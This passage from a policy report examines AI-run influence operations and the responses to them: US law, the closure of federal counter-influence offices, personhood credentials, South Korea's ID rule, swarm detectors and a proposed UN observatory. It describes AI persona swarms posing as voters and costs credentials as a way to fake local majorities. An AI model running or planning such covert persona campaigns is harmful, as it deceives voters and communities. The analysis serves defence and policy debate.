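The United States has no equivalent law. In 2024 its Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI in campaigns and said only that an existing ban on misrepresentation applies whatever the technology. That ban applies to candidates and their agents, according to The Regulatory Review, so it doesn't cover a foreign company posing as voters. Prosecutors have instead used laws on money laundering, sanctions and foreign agents. California and some other states require certain bots to identify themselves, but in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Covert operators are unlikely to obey a disclosure law, so its main use would be to give platforms and prosecutors grounds to act once they found an operator.

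American courts also protect anonymous political speech, which limits what Congress could require. The *Federalist Papers* argued for the US Constitution under a false name, and a broad law against hidden political identities would have applied to them too.

Since late 2024 the US federal government has closed or cut most of the bodies that worked on foreign influence. Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China's US disinformation campaigns* describes the changes at the State Department and in the intelligence agencies.

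| Body | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Exposed foreign propaganda aimed at audiences abroad | Lost its funding in December 2024 |
| Its successor office | Continued part of that work | Closed in April 2025 |
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigated covert foreign influence and warned platforms | Disbanded in February 2025 |
| Election disinformation team at CISA, the cybersecurity agency | Helped officials respond to false claims about voting | Staff put on leave in February 2025 |
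| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinated intelligence on foreign influence | Told in 2025 to shrink and merge into other offices |

The government's main reason is free speech. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to help censor Americans. When the State Department closed its successor office, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the office had spent millions of dollars silencing the people it was supposed to serve. The administration has also backed Meta against Europe's platform rules, according to L'Orient Today's *Meta to ban political ads in EU due to bloc's unworkable rules*.

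The complaint has some basis. The Global Engagement Center gave $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that also rated American news sites and ranked several conservative ones among the riskiest. The group says the money did not pay for those ratings. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The FBI had warned platforms to expect leaks of hacked material before the election, and Twitter suspected that the story was based on one. Much of the material later proved genuine, and Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, admitted that blocking the story was a mistake.

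Critics reply that the closures make it harder for the country to find real foreign operations. A platform can see that accounts are coordinated, but it usually can't follow payments or intercept messages between a contractor and a foreign government. Oxford Analytica expects private groups to take on more of the work. These groups would also lack those powers, and they aren't accountable to voters.

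The critics have the better argument about the investigators. The government could have stopped funding groups that rate American media, and banned officials from asking platforms to remove Americans' posts, without disbanding the teams that trace foreign money. Closing the offices removes the risk that they will misuse their contacts with platforms, but the public loses its best source of evidence about who is behind an operation.

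### Identity checks and a shared observatory

A more ambitious defence would require proof that each account belongs to a different person. Steven Adler and colleagues described in 2024 how this could work without revealing anyone's name. An organisation first checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then issues one to their phone. When they join a website, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. The site also receives a code that stays the same on every visit but differs from site to site. The site can therefore limit each person to one account without learning who they are or tracking them across other sites.

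Nobody has tested such credentials against an influence operation. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people have no formal identity documents, that biometric checks raise privacy problems, and that operators can hijack verified accounts. Operators could also rent credentials from real people. At $20 each, the 100 personas needed to make up a quarter of a community with 300 real members would cost $2,000. The same share of a platform with 100 million real users would require 33 million personas and cost $660 million, and the operator would have to find that many people willing to rent out their credentials. Credentials might therefore prevent fake majorities on a whole platform but do little to protect a local group.

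In 2007, South Korea introduced a cruder check that required large websites to verify commenters' identities. According to the country's communications regulator, the share of malicious comments fell by only about 1 percentage point in the first year. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of 35 million users from one company. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012 because it restricted speech with little public benefit. A credential that hides names would avoid the worst of these problems, but only if people trusted the organisation that issued it, and dissidents have good reason not to trust an issuer run by their own government.

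Schroeder and colleagues also propose software that continuously searches platforms for signs of AI swarms, and a browser tool that labels suspicious posts for users. Both would have the same problem with rare accounts as existing detectors, and a false label would publicly mark a real person as a bot. The researchers want independent audits to limit such mistakes, and simulated attacks to test the detectors before each election. But a simulation can only test a detector against the swarms that the simulation's designers imagined, and operators may build different ones.

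Their broadest proposal is an AI Influence Observatory backed by the United Nations. It would combine anonymised signs of coordination from platforms and AI companies with reports from independent researchers, then publish warnings that rated each incident by how sure it was of the source and how much harm it expected. A shared database would help, because AI companies and platforms each see only part of an operation. The harm ratings would be much less reliable, since effects are hard to measure.

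The observatory's board would include delegates from UN member states, among them perhaps Russia, China or other governments that run covert operations. A board of academics and companies would avoid this, but it would still have to decide which campaigns to call manipulation. One difficult case would be the American commentators RT's employees secretly paid for videos, because the opinions were apparently the commentators' own. Publishing who had paid for the videos would let viewers judge them without anyone having to delete them.
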